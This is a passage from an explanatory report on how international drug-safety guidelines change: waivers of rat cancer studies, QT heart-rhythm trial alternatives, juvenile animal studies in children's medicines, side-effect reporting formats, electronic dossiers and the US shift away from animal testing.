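In a discussion published as Lhasa Limited's *Insights from the experts*, the FDA's Tim McGovern said that companies that skip the rat study are usually still expected to do a mouse study. His colleague Todd Bourcier described cases in which the FDA had agreed that a two-year mouse study was unnecessary, but those medicines were already likely to pose a cancer risk to people.

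Bourcier also gave the best available figure on how often regulators agree about the new assessments. As of 2024, 22 cases had gone to two or more agencies, and the agencies had independently reached the same conclusion in 20 of them (91%). In the trial run, regulators had been unanimous in 28 of 45 cases (62%). The comparison overstates the improvement, because two agencies agree more easily than five and sponsors can now hold back their doubtful cases. The 91% figure is still encouraging for companies that feared contradictory answers.

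The agencies may have agreed that a study was necessary rather than that it could be waived, so the number of rat studies that sponsors have dropped is unknown. The FDA has set up a forum in which reviewers and members of its cancer committee discuss each submission. ACT Signature Webinars' *ICH S1B(R1)* reports that, in its early experience, the FDA has agreed with sponsors about as often as it expected from the trial run, and that the submissions vary in quality.

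The PMDA's comparison implies that the FDA received about 35 plans for rat studies a year between 2013 and 2015. If that rate still holds and sponsors can avoid 27% of the studies, they would run nine or ten fewer a year. Each study uses 500 to 700 rats, so this would spare roughly 5,000 to 7,000 rats a year.

### Lock-in or justified caution?

The 18 cases in which regulators wanted a rat study are good evidence for caution. Rats clearly developed tumours in six of them and clearly did not in nine, so the regulators had been right to think the result hard to predict. One cancer medicine caused intestinal cancer in rats at less than 0.4 times the exposure expected in patients. Its sponsor had also wanted the study, partly because some patients might take the medicine for a long time. Even if all five regulators could have changed the guideline quickly and easily, they would presumably still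 have asked for a study of a medicine like this one.

Caution is a weaker explanation for the 12 cases in which everyone agreed to skip the study. Sponsors had been running rat studies on such medicines for decades. Regulators had learned much more since 1997 about how drug targets relate to cancer. But checking for the three warning signs in the analysis of 182 compounds mostly required a microscope and standard tests for gene damage, which toxicologists already had in the 1990s, so they could have looked for the pattern much earlier.

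Lock-in helps to explain why they didn't. The evidence was scattered across companies' archives, and few companies would have had enough compounds to convince a regulator. A company that collected the evidence would have shared the benefit with its competitors, and would have gained little unless regulators in all its main markets accepted the conclusion. Running another rat study was expensive but predictable. By contrast, ICH members had already accepted weight-of-evidence assessments for biotechnology medicines, where sponsors had more need of an alternative because standard rodent studies are often unsuitable.

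Case 122 is the best argument for the regulators' decision not to act on the old data in 2012. It was one of the cases in which everyone would have waived the rat study, and only the trial run showed that this would have been a mistake. The regulators' decision to wait was much better than what ICH members did with the mouse tests of 1997, which they accepted before anyone had validated them.

The trial run gave the existing test an advantage. Sponsors had to show that they could predict what a rat study would find, or explain why the finding would not matter. Nobody had to show with similar rigour that rat studies predict cancer in people, which was the original doubt. Regulators had little choice, because cancers in patients can take decades to appear and the rat study was the only practical standard for comparison. Any replacement for an established test is likely to face this problem,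 even if only one regulator is involved.

The FDA could probably have finished sooner by acting alone. At 35 plans a year, a compulsory scheme would have produced 50 assessments in about a year and a half. The last rat results would have arrived around 2018, and the FDA might have changed its guidance a year later, three years before the ICH did. But most global sponsors would have gained little from an American waiver while European or Japanese regulators still wanted the study, so the FDA had little reason to go first. Lock-in would lead an agency to make that choice, but so would a simple wish to have other regulators check its judgment on a cancer test.

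## Guidelines that changed more easily: heart rhythm and children's medicines

The FDA began waiving a heart-safety trial before other regulators did, though it did not move first on the two-year rat study. ICH members had recommended the heart trial since 2005. By January 2015, the FDA had begun to let some sponsors skip it, according to *IQ QTc Working Group Completion* (2015), a notice from the IQ Consortium, an industry research group. ICH members amended their guideline that December.

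### The QT interval and the dedicated trial

The QT interval is the part of an electrocardiogram that shows how long the heart's main pumping chambers take to fire and recover, roughly 400 milliseconds in a healthy adult. It gets shorter as the heart beats faster, so researchers correct it for heart rate and call the result QTc. Some medicines lengthen the interval, usually by blocking hERG, a potassium channel in heart cells. This can lead to torsade de pointes, a rare heart rhythm disturbance that can cause sudden death. According to *Update on ICH E14/S7B Cardiac Safety Regulations* (Lester, 2021), regulators began to focus on the problem in the 1990s, after otherwise healthy people taking the antihistamine Seldane died.

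ICH members agreed on two guidelines in May 2005, S7B for tests in cells and animals and E14 for trials in people. The FDA issued both that October. Torsade is too rare to show up in most trials, so both guidelines use the QT interval as a warning sign. E14, *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005), recommends a dedicated trial, called a thorough QT study, for most new medicines that reach the bloodstream.

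In this trial, healthy volunteers take the medicine, often at well above the normal dose, and researchers compare their electrocardiograms with those of volunteers on placebo. Some volunteers take a drug known to lengthen the interval slightly, usually the antibiotic moxifloxacin. If the trial fails to detect that drug's effect, it could also have missed a similar effect from the new medicine.

Regulators become concerned when a medicine lengthens the interval by more than about 5 milliseconds on average, because drugs with smaller effects don't appear to cause torsade. A medicine passes if the upper bound of the one-sided 95% confidence interval for its average effect is below 10 milliseconds. If it fails, its sponsor has to collect more electrocardiograms in later trials, but the medicine isn't banned or presumed dangerous.

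A dedicated trial generally costs a few million dollars. E14 recommends running it early so the results can guide later trials. The FDA's Norman Stockbridge told Applied Clinical Trials (2016) that in practice sponsors ran it late because it was a special study. *The cost-effectiveness of drug regulation* (Bouvy, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2012) estimated that when a new antipsychotic lengthens the interval, E14 costs about €2.4 million for each sudden cardiac death prevented, with electrocardiograms as the main expense.

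### A cheaper way to measure the same thing

In the original analysis, researchers test each time point separately. Suppose they record the QT interval at 12 times after a dose. The medicine passes only if the upper bound is below 10 milliseconds at all 12. If a harmless medicine has a 2% chance of failing at each point, and these failures are independent, its chance of failing at least once is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. Sponsors reduced this risk mainly by enrolling more volunteers.

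The alternative relates the QT interval to the amount of the drug in each volunteer's blood. In its simplest form, researchers combine the recordings from all doses and times and fit a line:

change in QTc = *a* + *b* × concentration

Researchers use the line to predict the change at the highest concentration patients are likely to reach, for example when someone with kidney disease takes the maximum dose. The upper bound of that prediction has to be below 10 milliseconds. Every recording contributes to one estimate, so they need fewer volunteers. They can also make the recordings during the first trials in people, where sponsors already raise the dose step by step. Adding them to such a trial costs a tiny fraction of what a dedicated trial does, according to Applied Clinical Trials.

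E14 had already listed this analysis in 2005 as a possible alternative. To test whether it would work in a small trial, the IQ Consortium joined with the Cardiac Safety Research Consortium, a partnership of academics, companies and government. *Results From the IQ‐CSRC Prospective Study* (Darpo, Benson and colleagues, 2015) describes the trial, which tested five drugs known to lengthen the interval and one, the allergy medicine levocetirizine, known not to. Nine healthy volunteers took each drug and six took placebo. For each of the five QT-lengthening drugs, the researchers chose one dose to lengthen the interval by 10–12 milliseconds and another to lengthen it by 15–20.

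The analysis classified all six drugs correctly. For five of them, the line sloped upwards, and the researchers could not rule out an effect above 10 milliseconds even at the lower dose. For levocetirizine, the sixth, they could rule out an effect that large at six times the usual dose.

Five positive drugs is fewer than the six carcinogens used to validate the engineered mice, and a method that detects only 60% of such drugs would still catch all five about 8% of the time. The small number matters less here because a new trial that is too small or has noisy measurements produces a wider confidence interval, which makes the medicine more likely to fail. Chance errors therefore mostly cause false alarms. The p53 mouse test lacked this protection, because a study too small to detect a carcinogen gave a negative result.

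The safeguard doesn't help when the model assumes the wrong relationship between a drug's concentration in the blood and its effect on the QT interval. *FDA's insights* (Ji, Johannesen and Garnett, 2025) describes macimorelin, a drug whose effect lagged behind its concentration for unknown reasons. A model that allowed for the delay and was fitted to the dedicated trial's single high dose might have predicted a smaller effect at lower doses. But in an earlier trial, the QT interval followed the same course at two lower doses as it did at the high dose.

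The two consortia presented the results at an FDA site on 12 December 2014, and ICH members changed the official advice almost exactly a year later. Stockbridge and two other FDA scientists co-wrote the study, so the agency had helped produce the evidence it would rely on. Stockbridge thought agreement on how to validate such models had been the bigger factor in the change.

### Amending E14 through questions and answers

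ICH members have amended E14 through an official set of questions and answers, which now also covers S7B, but have never rewritten the guideline itself. The dates below are when ICH members approved each text, according to the history in FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026).

| Date | Main additions or changes |
|---|---|
| 4 June 2008 | First answers, on reading electrocardiograms and designing the dedicated trial |
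| 5 April 2012 | New technology, sex differences, heart-rate correction and monitoring in later trials |
| 21 March 2014 | Concentration analysis, drug combinations, large proteins and special cases |
| 10 December 2015 | Concentration analysis can be the main basis for a decision |
| 21 February 2022 | Laboratory and animal evidence can support a smaller human study |
| 20 August 2026 | Newer kinds of medicine, and substitutes for the standard laboratory and animal tests |

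Applied Clinical Trials' *An Alternative Path to TQT Studies* (2016) called the 2015 change the largest revision of the answers since E14 took effect. The new answer let sponsors use early trials instead of a dedicated one. Sponsors could also omit the comparison drug if they tested concentrations far enough above those expected in patients. The EU took up the change in January 2016, and the timetable in EMA's *ICH guideline E14* (2016) lists no public consultation.

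Many medicines can't safely reach the required concentration, which is commonly twice the highest level expected in patients. Only 42% of the QT studies submitted to the FDA between 2016 and 2020 reached it, according to an analysis Lester cites. Since 2022, a sponsor has been able to stop at the highest expected level if the medicine has little effect on the hERG channel in cells and doesn't lengthen the QT interval in animals. Companies had little reason to object, because they had used laboratory evidence this way for two decades, according to a comment from EFPIA, the European industry federation.

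Ji and colleagues give the example of nirmatrelvir, the antiviral in Paxlovid. Its sponsor studied only 10 volunteers, in whom the drug reached 1.5 times its highest expected concentration. Tests in cells and monkeys showed no sign of a problem, and the FDA accepted the combined evidence instead of a dedicated trial.

The 2022 amendment was adopted about 18 months after European consultation on the draft opened in August 2020, according to EMA's *ICH guideline E14/S7B* (2022). That was slower than the S1B addendum on rat studies, which took 15 months from its finished draft. A question-and-answer document can spare members from reopening an entire guideline, but they still have to agree on the change and may consult the public.

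Amending a guideline this way also leaves outdated advice in the original. Under E14, sponsors should submit QT data corrected with two formulas, Bazett's and Fridericia's. Since 2012 the official answer has been that Bazett's formula is inferior and usually unnecessary, but someone who read only E14 wouldn't know that. The guideline is about 14 pages long, and the answers on E14 and S7B now fill about 50.

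### How many dedicated trials sponsors avoid

Ji and colleagues at the FDA counted 424 reports of QT studies that the agency reviewed between January 2016 and July 2024. Dedicated trials fell from 75% of the reports in 2016 to 47% in 2017 and 41% in 2023. Over the whole period, 26% of the reports, or about 110, used early trials instead. Most of those sponsors would have needed a dedicated trial under the 2005 text, so the change has probably spared them around 13 dedicated trials a year.

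The number of dedicated trials stayed about the same because sponsors submitted more QT studies in total, but the trials became smaller. Median sample sizes were 35–67% lower in trials that used the concentration analysis, depending on the design.

In 72% of the 134 dedicated trials conducted since 2016, the sponsor had not asked to use the alternative. In the other 38, the sponsor had asked, and the FDA had refused 36 of those requests, most often because the concentrations were too low. That refusal rate is misleading because the sample leaves out sponsors who got permission and so never ran a dedicated trial. Ji and colleagues did not systematically track how often the FDA refused requests overall.

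A refusal sets a sponsor back much less here than with the rat study. The early recordings are cheap, and if one regulator isn't satisfied, the sponsor can usually run a dedicated trial, which takes months rather than years, while its patient trials continue. A sponsor can therefore try the early recordings without being nearly certain that every regulator will accept them.

It's unclear how many companies used the FDA's waivers before other regulators agreed to the change. Only 6% of the reports in 2016 relied on early trials. Companies may have been waiting for the ICH, as you'd expect with lock-in, but they had probably planned many of those studies before the waivers began.

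### The harder change

The 2015 amendment made the QT interval cheaper to measure, but regulators continued to use it as the warning sign. The interval is a sensitive sign that raises many false alarms. Verapamil, for example, blocks the hERG channel but isn't considered a cause of dangerous rhythms. Lester thinks companies may have abandoned useful medicines because of results like this. The concentration analysis has the same weakness. *Electrocardiographic Biomarkers for Detection of Drug-Induced Late Sodium Current Block* points out that it can't separate drugs with a high risk of torsade from those with a low risk.

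In 2013, a group of public and private organisations proposed a more ambitious replacement, the Comprehensive In Vitro Proarrhythmia Assay. It would estimate the risk of torsade more directly, using several ion channels, computer models and heart cells grown from human stem cells. To validate it, researchers had to show that it could distinguish drugs that cause this rare event in patients from drugs that don't, not just that it gave the same number of milliseconds as the old trial.

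ICH members accepted parts of this approach gradually. The 2022 answers included principles for judging such models. ICH members did not agree until August 2026, 13 years after the proposal, that qualified tests in human cells or by computer could replace the standard hERG test or the animal QT study. Slides from PMDA, Japan's regulator, list less animal testing among the aims of that round. Sponsors still have to show that a new test is good enough, and the ICH offers little help with this. It has stated in its answers since 2012 that its process is "not well suited to the qualification or validation of new technology".

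Laboratory and animal tests can miss drugs that lengthen the QT interval. *Modelling of clinical TQT studies outcomes from preclinical cardiovascular safety pharmacology studies* examines 43 drugs that did so in dedicated trials, 28 of which had shown no sign of it in earlier tests. Those tests predate the 2022 standards, so newer ones may miss fewer drugs, but the result still supports the decision to keep asking for recordings in people.

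### Children's medicines and S11

S11 is the guideline on nonclinical studies for children's medicines. A medicine that is safe for adults may harm organs that are still growing, so sponsors sometimes test it in young animals, usually rats. American, European and Japanese regulators each had their own guidance before S11. All three recommended deciding case by case whether to do these studies, but they had not agreed on when one was necessary.

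Under S11, the sponsor must decide whether the existing data leave a concern about children that a study in young animals could resolve. The sponsor considers the age of the youngest patients, the length of treatment, the medicine's effects on developing organs and what doctors already know from adults. If a study is necessary, it includes a core set of measurements, and the sponsor adds others only to address particular concerns.

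S11 was slow to write. ICH members had a concept paper in 2014, and the guideline took effect in the EU in September 2020. But since then, regulators have been able to change which studies they ask for without revising it.

*From guideline to practice* (Tavares, Chien and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the EMA's first three years with S11. In the EU, a company developing a new medicine must agree on a plan for studying it in children, including any animal studies. The EMA approved 545 plans between November 2020 and October 2023. The review covers 127 that the agency's nonclinical experts had examined in depth, so the results may not apply to simpler cases.

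Of the 127 plans, 79 proposed no young-animal study, 12 included one that the sponsor had already started or finished, and 36 included one that had not begun. The EMA removed 13 (36%) of the studies that had not begun, changed 12 and left 11 as they were. Tavares and colleagues count the first two groups together when they report that "close to 70%" were removed or modified. The EMA also added studies to four plans that had none, so the number of studies still to be done fell by a quarter, from 36 to 27.

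The EMA usually removed a study because earlier tests had found no organ at risk, or because the organ at risk was largely mature by the age of the intended patients. Ten of the 13 removals were for medicines whose youngest patients would be at least two years old. Some modifications expanded the study. Six added measurements, and three lengthened the dosing and recovery periods.

The EMA recommended an extra young-animal study in 3% of plans under S11, down from 26% in an earlier review of 97 plans from 2008–2010. Tavares and colleagues acknowledge that better knowledge of how organs develop may explain part of the fall. Their review also doesn't show whether the EMA was right to remove the studies, because nobody ran them to check what they would have found. Regulators had demanded that kind of check before they would waive the two-year rat study.

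### Why these changes were easier

The S1B addendum was also a short amendment that introduced a weight-of-evidence assessment, yet the revision took ten years, so neither feature is enough to make change fast. The heart-rhythm amendment of 2015 had the advantage of a substitute method that researchers could check quickly with a small volunteer study. Both methods measured the effect on heart rhythm in milliseconds, so regulators could compare the results with the same limit. To check a prediction about rat tumours, regulators had to wait about three years for each study and then decide what the tumours meant for people.

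S11 had a different advantage. It was not replacing a fixed test that every sponsor had to run, so nobody had to prove that an assessment could predict that test's results. Regulators can also apply new science as it appears. Many sponsors still propose dosing rats from seven days old, possibly because of a diagram in S11. Researchers now think that a rat's brain, gut and kidneys at that age are less mature than a newborn baby's. In one plan for children aged two and over, the EMA had the sponsor start dosing at 14 days instead, without waiting for ICH members to change the diagram.

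### What flexible texts cost sponsors

When a guideline leaves more to judgment, sponsors know less about what each regulator will accept. Lester complains that the draft of the 2022 answers did not specify how large a safety margin the hERG test should show, or how to prove that an animal study was sensitive enough. The 2015 answer also lacked detail, so in 2018 scientists from the FDA and industry published a paper recommending a standard model and study design. The FDA now compares the hERG margin with results for reference drugs tested in the same way, so a sponsor has to supply evidence for its threshold.

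With S11, the EMA asked for clarification on 80 of the 127 plans. In 51 of those cases, the sponsor had to answer the questions but the strategy for nonclinical studies stayed the same. Some of this work was avoidable, because sponsors often hadn't explained what a finding in adult animals meant for children.

Regulators can also disagree about what testing is needed. At least three of the 36 planned studies were included because a regulator outside the EU had asked for them. The EMA had questioned whether one of these was needed, but it stayed in the plan because the sponsor was going to run it anyway. The EMA's choice of a 14-day-old rat could cause similar trouble if another regulator expects a younger one.

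Tavares and colleagues recommend asking regulators in parallel before a study starts, but sponsors sometimes start without waiting even for the EMA. The agency questioned six of the 12 plans whose studies were already under way or finished, and none of those studies changed.

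## Report and dossier formats, and the cost of replacing them

The American, European and Japanese regulators took 13 years to move fully to the current format for side-effect reports after the ICH published it. ICH members agreed on a new format for applications in 2015, and of those three regulators only Japan's has stopped accepting the old one. Reporting formats ought to be easier to change than safety tests, because nobody has to prove that a new format predicts cancer or a dangerous heart rhythm. Neither change involved much scientific dispute, so the delays show how long it can take to replace a shared standard even after everyone has agreed on the replacement.

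### From one doctor to several regulators

Suppose a doctor in Lyon admits a man with liver failure two weeks after he started a new medicine, and tells the company that sells it. For a valid report, the company needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable source, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. It doesn't need proof that the medicine caused the liver failure.

The company then works out how quickly it has to report. ICH members agreed on common definitions of "serious" and "unexpected" reactions in 1994, in the guideline E2A. A reaction is serious if it kills the patient, threatens their life, leads to a hospital stay or prolongs one, or causes lasting disability or a birth defect. Doctors can also count other medically important events as serious. A reaction is unexpected if its nature or severity doesn't match the existing product information.

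Under E2A, which covers clinical trials, a company has 7 days to tell regulators about an unexpected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening, and 15 days for other serious unexpected reactions. A later guideline, E2D, applies the 15-day limit to medicines on the market, but regulators' rules still differ for less urgent cases.

| Reaction to a marketed medicine | European Union | United States | Japan |
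|---|---|---|---|
| Serious and unexpected | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| Serious but already in the product information | 15 days | Periodic report | Usually 30 days for non-fatal cases in Japan |
| Not serious | 90 days for cases in Europe | Periodic report | Periodic report if unexpected |

Product information also varies between countries, so the same liver failure may be unexpected in one and expected in another.

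Next, the company's safety staff translate the doctor's words into a term from MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities. One doctor may write "liver failure" and another "hepatic failure", but both cases end up under the same term, so a computer can count them together.

The guideline E2B specifies the electronic message that carries the report. The message has fields for the patient's age and sex, the medicine and dose, the dates, the test results, the outcome and a written account. The company's database produces the message and sends it through a secure gateway, and the regulator's system returns an acknowledgement. In Europe, the message goes to EudraVigilance, a central database that the EMA runs for all the national regulators.

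The company can't send the same message everywhere. ICH (2026) explains in its training slides that the common guide covers most requirements but leaves some out because laws differ. Each regulator therefore publishes a regional guide. The EU makes some optional fields compulsory, and the FDA has fields for the patient's race and ethnicity. According to PMDA, Japan adds its own "J data elements" and asks for certain dates and times in Japan Standard Time, even for overseas cases. Japan also uses the system to collect research findings and news of foreign recalls, which have their own report categories in *Partial Revision of "Post-marketing Reports of Adverse Reactions, etc."* (2024), a notice from Japan's health ministry (MHLW).

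Regulators can revise these additions without the ICH's agreement. For example, in the same notice, the ministry enlarged one Japanese field from two digits to three and added a code for trials that combine phases 1 and 3.

### Why regulators want the same form

Common formats let regulators pool and compare reports, which matters most for rare reactions. Suppose a medicine causes liver failure in one of every 100,000 patients. A country with 200,000 users would have about two cases, which doctors could easily blame on something else. Ten such countries would have about 20, and a pattern would be much easier to see, even if doctors reported only half.

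Before Brazil joined the ICH in 2018, its national regulator and the state of São Paulo ran separate reporting systems, and neither could handle E2B files. Brazil replaced them with VigiFlow, which the WHO's drug-monitoring centre in Uppsala developed around the third version of E2B. About 100 of the 160 countries in the WHO's monitoring programme used VigiFlow at the start of 2025. A regulator with little money can therefore join the common system without building its own software.

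### Replacing the second version of E2B

The ICH published the third version, E2B(R3), in 2013. The table shows when each founding regulator introduced it for marketed medicines. The Japanese dates and the European start date come from the ICH's slides, and the European deadline from EMA's *Mandatory use of international standard for the reporting of side effects*. The American dates come from the FDA.

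| Regulator | Accepted the third version | Required it | Accepted both versions for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1 April 2016 | April 2019 | 3 years |
| European Union | 22 November 2017 | 30 June 2022 | 4 years 7 months |
| United States | 16 January 2024 | 1 October 2026 | 2 years 8 months |

The FDA extended its final deadline by six months. On a separate schedule for clinical trial reports, it began accepting the third version in April 2024 and required commercial sponsors to use it from April 2026. Its vaccine system had used the third version since 2015, so the agency had long known how to receive such reports.

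A transition period in one country gives companies time to change their software. It doesn't help much if another country isn't ready when the period ends. For a company that reports to several regulators, the time during which it must use both versions is

forced overlap = latest date any regulator starts accepting the new version − earliest date any regulator requires it

From April 2019 to January 2024, a company reporting to all three of these regulators had to use both versions, because Japan took only the new one for electronic messages and the FDA's main drug database took only the old one. Before that period, the company could have sent the old version to all three, and afterwards it could have sent the new one. Japan could have spared companies this overlap by waiting for the FDA, but it would have gone without better data for almost five more years.

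The new version is better mainly because it records more detail. Under the old one, companies marked seriousness only for the case as a whole. If a patient had liver failure and a rash, the seriousness field didn't show which was serious. In the new version, companies mark each reaction separately. It also lets companies correct an earlier report without cancelling it, and give a coded reason when information is missing.

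Software can convert a new report into the old format by discarding detail, but it can't add detail to an old report that nobody entered. The ICH warns that conversion affects data quality and analysis. The written account can contain 100,000 characters in the new format but only 20,000 in the old one, so the ICH suggests that companies sending both may want to keep to 20,000 to avoid having the end cut off. A company that does this gives up part of the new format's benefit until every regulator it reports to has switched.

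Regulators also had to deal with both versions. Japan's slides describe keeping the original reports in a separate database for each version and converting the old ones so that staff could search everything together. Japan also ran a large pilot with companies, and about 80 members of its industry association helped write a guidebook. In Europe, the technical design and the scripts for moving data took six months before development started.

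The FDA's delay had several causes. According to FDA slides, the agency decided to introduce the new version for trials and marketed medicines together, partly because companies suggested it, so it had to wait for final guidance, revised technical specifications and software suppliers. The slides don't mention doubts about the new version, and FDA's *Electronic Submission of Postmarketing Individual Case Safety Reports* (2026) gives better data and easier analysis as reasons for adopting it.

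Small companies avoided much of the expense because both the FDA and the EMA let companies without suitable software type reports into a web form. This works well for a company with a few cases a month, but not for one with thousands.

### The Common Technical Document

ICH members agreed on a shared structure for applications, the Common Technical Document, in 2000. A company arranges its evidence in five modules:

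- Module 1 contains forms, proposed labels and other regional documents.
- Module 2 contains summaries and overviews.
- Module 3 covers manufacture and quality.
- Module 4 contains the nonclinical studies.
- Module 5 contains the studies in people.

Module 1 isn't strictly part of the common document, because each regulator decides what goes in it. A regulator can change its Module 1 forms without asking the other ICH members. The other modules have common headings, but regulators can still want different studies under the same heading.

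Loebel's *How Did We Get Here?* describes how FDA reviewers worked before electronic applications. A company could deliver a truckload of paper, and in the 1990s a reviewer might wait several days for someone to fetch one volume from storage. Companies then began loading their applications onto computers and lending these to the FDA, so reviewers ended up with a separate computer for each medicine, all in the same tiny office.

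The electronic Common Technical Document, or eCTD, solved most of this. According to *ICH Takes Step Toward New eCTD Version* (Mezher, 2015), ICH members adopted version 3.0 in 2003 and version 3.2.2 in 2008. Each submission includes a computer-readable table of contents that identifies every document and where it belongs. It also shows whether a document is new or replaces an earlier one, so a reviewer can find the current text after years of amendments. By 2022, 94% of submissions to the FDA used the format.

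### Version 4 of the electronic dossier

The FDA began work on a successor in 2005 because it wanted one system for medicines, medical devices, food additives and tobacco. ICH members agreed on the result, eCTD version 4, in December 2015. The older version has a fixed table of contents. In version 4, companies attach standard labels to each document, and the regulator's software uses the labels to build the table. Companies can replace one document with several, or correct a label without sending the document again.

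| Regulator | Accepts version 4 | Requires version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Since April 2022 | Since April 2026 |
| European Union | Since 2025, starting with a pilot for centrally approved medicines | Early 2028 for centrally approved medicines |
| United States | Since 16 September 2024, for new applications | 2029 |

Japan's dates come from Saito (2025), *eCTD v4 実装促進のための情報提供*, a presentation for Japan's regulator. The presentation describes the 2026 deadline as a plan, but the trade site MedDeviceGuide reported after the deadline that Japan had made version 4 mandatory on 1 April. The American start date comes from FDA's *Electronic Common Technical Document (eCTD)*, and the 2029 deadline comes from Eglovitch (2026), *FDA, EMA officials encourage companies to pilot eCTD 4.0*.

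EMA's *eCTD v4.0 Timeline* once set a 2026 European deadline for centrally approved medicines, but the agency later moved it to 2027 and then to early 2028. Medicines submitted to national regulators are harder to include because those regulators have no shared document store and use different review software.

Other regulators have also fallen behind. Between January 2024 and July 2025, Brazil, Canada, South Korea, Switzerland and Australia all postponed their planned start for accepting version 4 from 2025 or 2026 to 2027, according to two sets of slides from PMDA.

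Companies didn't hurry to switch either. Japan received 7 formal applications in version 4 in the first fiscal year, 22 in the second, 41 in the third, and 52 in the fourth up to mid-November 2025. We can't tell what share these were without the total number of applications, but the slow start suggests that many companies saw little advantage in going first.

They had some reason to wait. One of the main attractions of version 4 was that regulators could use the same format to send back questions and decisions, but Japan, the United States and the EU all left this out of their initial plans. Loebel adds that the FDA had already built some of the other improvements into its regional part of version 3. The agency also abandoned at least one attempt at new review software, and the Covid-19 pandemic interrupted plans in many places.

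Applications already in the old format are another obstacle. A company keeps adding to an application for as long as it sells the medicine, which may be decades. The FDA accepts version 4 only for new applications. In February 2026, its project manager Jonathan Resnick expected a way to move existing ones to be ready by the autumn, but in August the FDA's *Electronic Common Technical Document (eCTD) v4.0* still listed this as a future phase. Even a company that wants to use version 4 for everything in America must therefore keep its old software. *eCTD v4.0 analysis based on first experiences in the US and Japan* (2025) describes managing two formats as one of the main problems of the transition.

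The dates are in a better order than they were for E2B, because Japan, the United States and the EU had all begun to accept at least some new applications in version 4 before Japan made it compulsory. A company with a new, centrally approved medicine therefore doesn't have to prepare both versions for these three. It still does if it also sells in Canada or Switzerland before they accept version 4.

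These delays are only weak evidence of lock-in. Japan moved first both times, and companies went along. They could produce a second file from largely the same data, which is far cheaper than running another two-year rat study. Most of the delay seems to have come from ordinary problems with budgets, software and old records. In its advice to countries adopting the eCTD, EFPIA (2021) lists budgeting, planning, specifications, software development, two kinds of testing and a voluntary period before any mandate. A regulator would have to do most of this even if no other country used the format.

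### Why MedDRA changes twice a year

MedDRA changes much more often than E2B or the eCTD. A standing organisation maintains it for the ICH and publishes a new version every March and September. Users can propose a term at any time, and medical staff review the proposals. Companies pay a subscription based on their revenue, while regulators use the dictionary for free. The maintainers therefore have a budget and permanent staff, whereas ICH working groups are made up of experts who have other jobs.

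The vocabulary has five levels. The lowest level has more than 80,000 specific terms, close to the words that doctors use. These belong to preferred terms such as "hepatic failure", which belong to broader groups. The highest level has 27 classes, most of them for parts of the body or types of disease. The maintainers change only the two lowest levels in the September version and save changes to the broader groups for March.

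Users can handle MedDRA's updates because most of them add or adjust terms without changing the dictionary's structure, so a company can load the new file into the same software. The maintainers mark outdated lowest-level terms as no longer current instead of deleting them, which keeps old reports readable. Each E2B message also records the MedDRA version it uses, and regulators and companies usually switch to a new version on a common date about two months after its release. Users know the update dates years ahead and can set aside staff for them.

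Updates still cause some work. If the maintainers move a preferred term to another group, the number of cases in both groups changes even though no patient's condition has changed. Analysts who compare reports from several years first have to convert them all to the same version of the terminology. The schedule can also be too slow in an emergency, so in the spring of 2020 the maintainers added terms for Covid-19 outside the normal cycle.

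MedDRA's method wouldn't have solved every problem with E2B. Adding a code to a list is easy, but recording seriousness for each reaction meant changing how databases stored a case. Regulators can make some changes to E2B by adding codes. In March 2026, the FDA published the revised E2D guideline, and its database now accepts three new codes for the source of a report: patient support programmes, market research, and organised data collection through a digital platform. The codes fit into an existing field, so companies don't need a fourth version of the message.

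### What the form leaves out

Information that has no field tends to go unreported or end up in the written account, where it is hard to count. For example, before the new source codes, a company could only mark a case from a patient support programme as coming from some other kind of study. A regulator could not readily separate those cases from the rest, even if the company's staff knew where each one came from.

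Japan had the same trouble with details required by its own law. Under the second version of E2B, companies described some of them in the written account. Industry proposed separate Japanese fields for the third version, and these made the information searchable. Regional fields are inconvenient for global companies, but they let a regulator collect useful information before other countries agree that it matters.

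The vocabulary used to code events can also obscure what doctors recorded. In a 1990s trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in teenagers, the sponsor used an older dictionary and coded suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability", which most readers would take to mean mood swings. Researchers who later recoded the records with MedDRA found more suicidal events than were apparent from the original article.

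Reporters may leave a new field blank. E2B has a field for the batch number, which investigators need if a manufacturing fault may have caused the reaction, but it is often empty because the doctor or patient doesn't know the number. More fields also take more time to complete, and a busy doctor may decide not to report at all. Anyone designing a form, whether for drug reactions or for incidents with AI models, has to choose which questions are worth the extra time and the risk of fewer reports before knowing what the next serious problem will look like.

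Regulators can't tell how common a harm is from case reports alone. The liver failure report from Lyon describes one patient and contains nothing about the people who took the same medicine without harm. If regulators receive 20 such reports, the risk could be one in 1,000 or one in a million, depending on how many people took the medicine and how many cases went unreported. To estimate the risk, they need prescription records or a separate study.

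## The US move away from animal testing since 2022

When Japan switched reporting formats early, companies could comply by sending it a second file, but if any regulator still requires an animal study, companies have to run it even if the FDA no longer does. The FDA's attempt to cut animal testing ahead of other regulators is therefore the hardest test so far of whether ICH guidelines are locked in. The FDA is well placed to succeed because it controls a very large market, has the support of Congress, and regulates companies that would like to run fewer studies. If sponsors still keep running the old studies for other regulators, smaller regulators would have little hope of changing a shared requirement by themselves.

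### What each step did in law

For decades, American law required sponsors to submit preclinical tests, "including tests on animals", before trying a medicine in people. In December 2022, Congress passed the FDA Modernization Act 2.0, which replaced that wording with "nonclinical tests". The new term covers animal studies, tests on human cells, computer models and organ chips, small devices lined with living cells that imitate part of an organ. *FDA Publishes New Draft Guidance on Reducing Animal Testing* (Klock and Werner, 2025) explains that sponsors can therefore use non-animal evidence to support a first trial in people. FDA reviewers can still reject the evidence if they find it unconvincing.

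| Date | Step | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | FDA Modernization Act 2.0 | Changed the statute to allow non-animal evidence |
| 10 April 2025 | FDA roadmap | None, because it is a plan |
| 2 December 2025 | Draft guidance on antibody medicines | None as a draft, and non-binding once final |
| 18 March 2026 | Draft guidance on validating non-animal methods | None as a draft, and non-binding once final |
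| June 2026 | Draft guidance on cancer medicines | None as a draft, and non-binding once final |
| 21 September 2026 | Direct final rule | Changes the wording of binding regulations from 4 February 2027, unless the FDA withdraws it |

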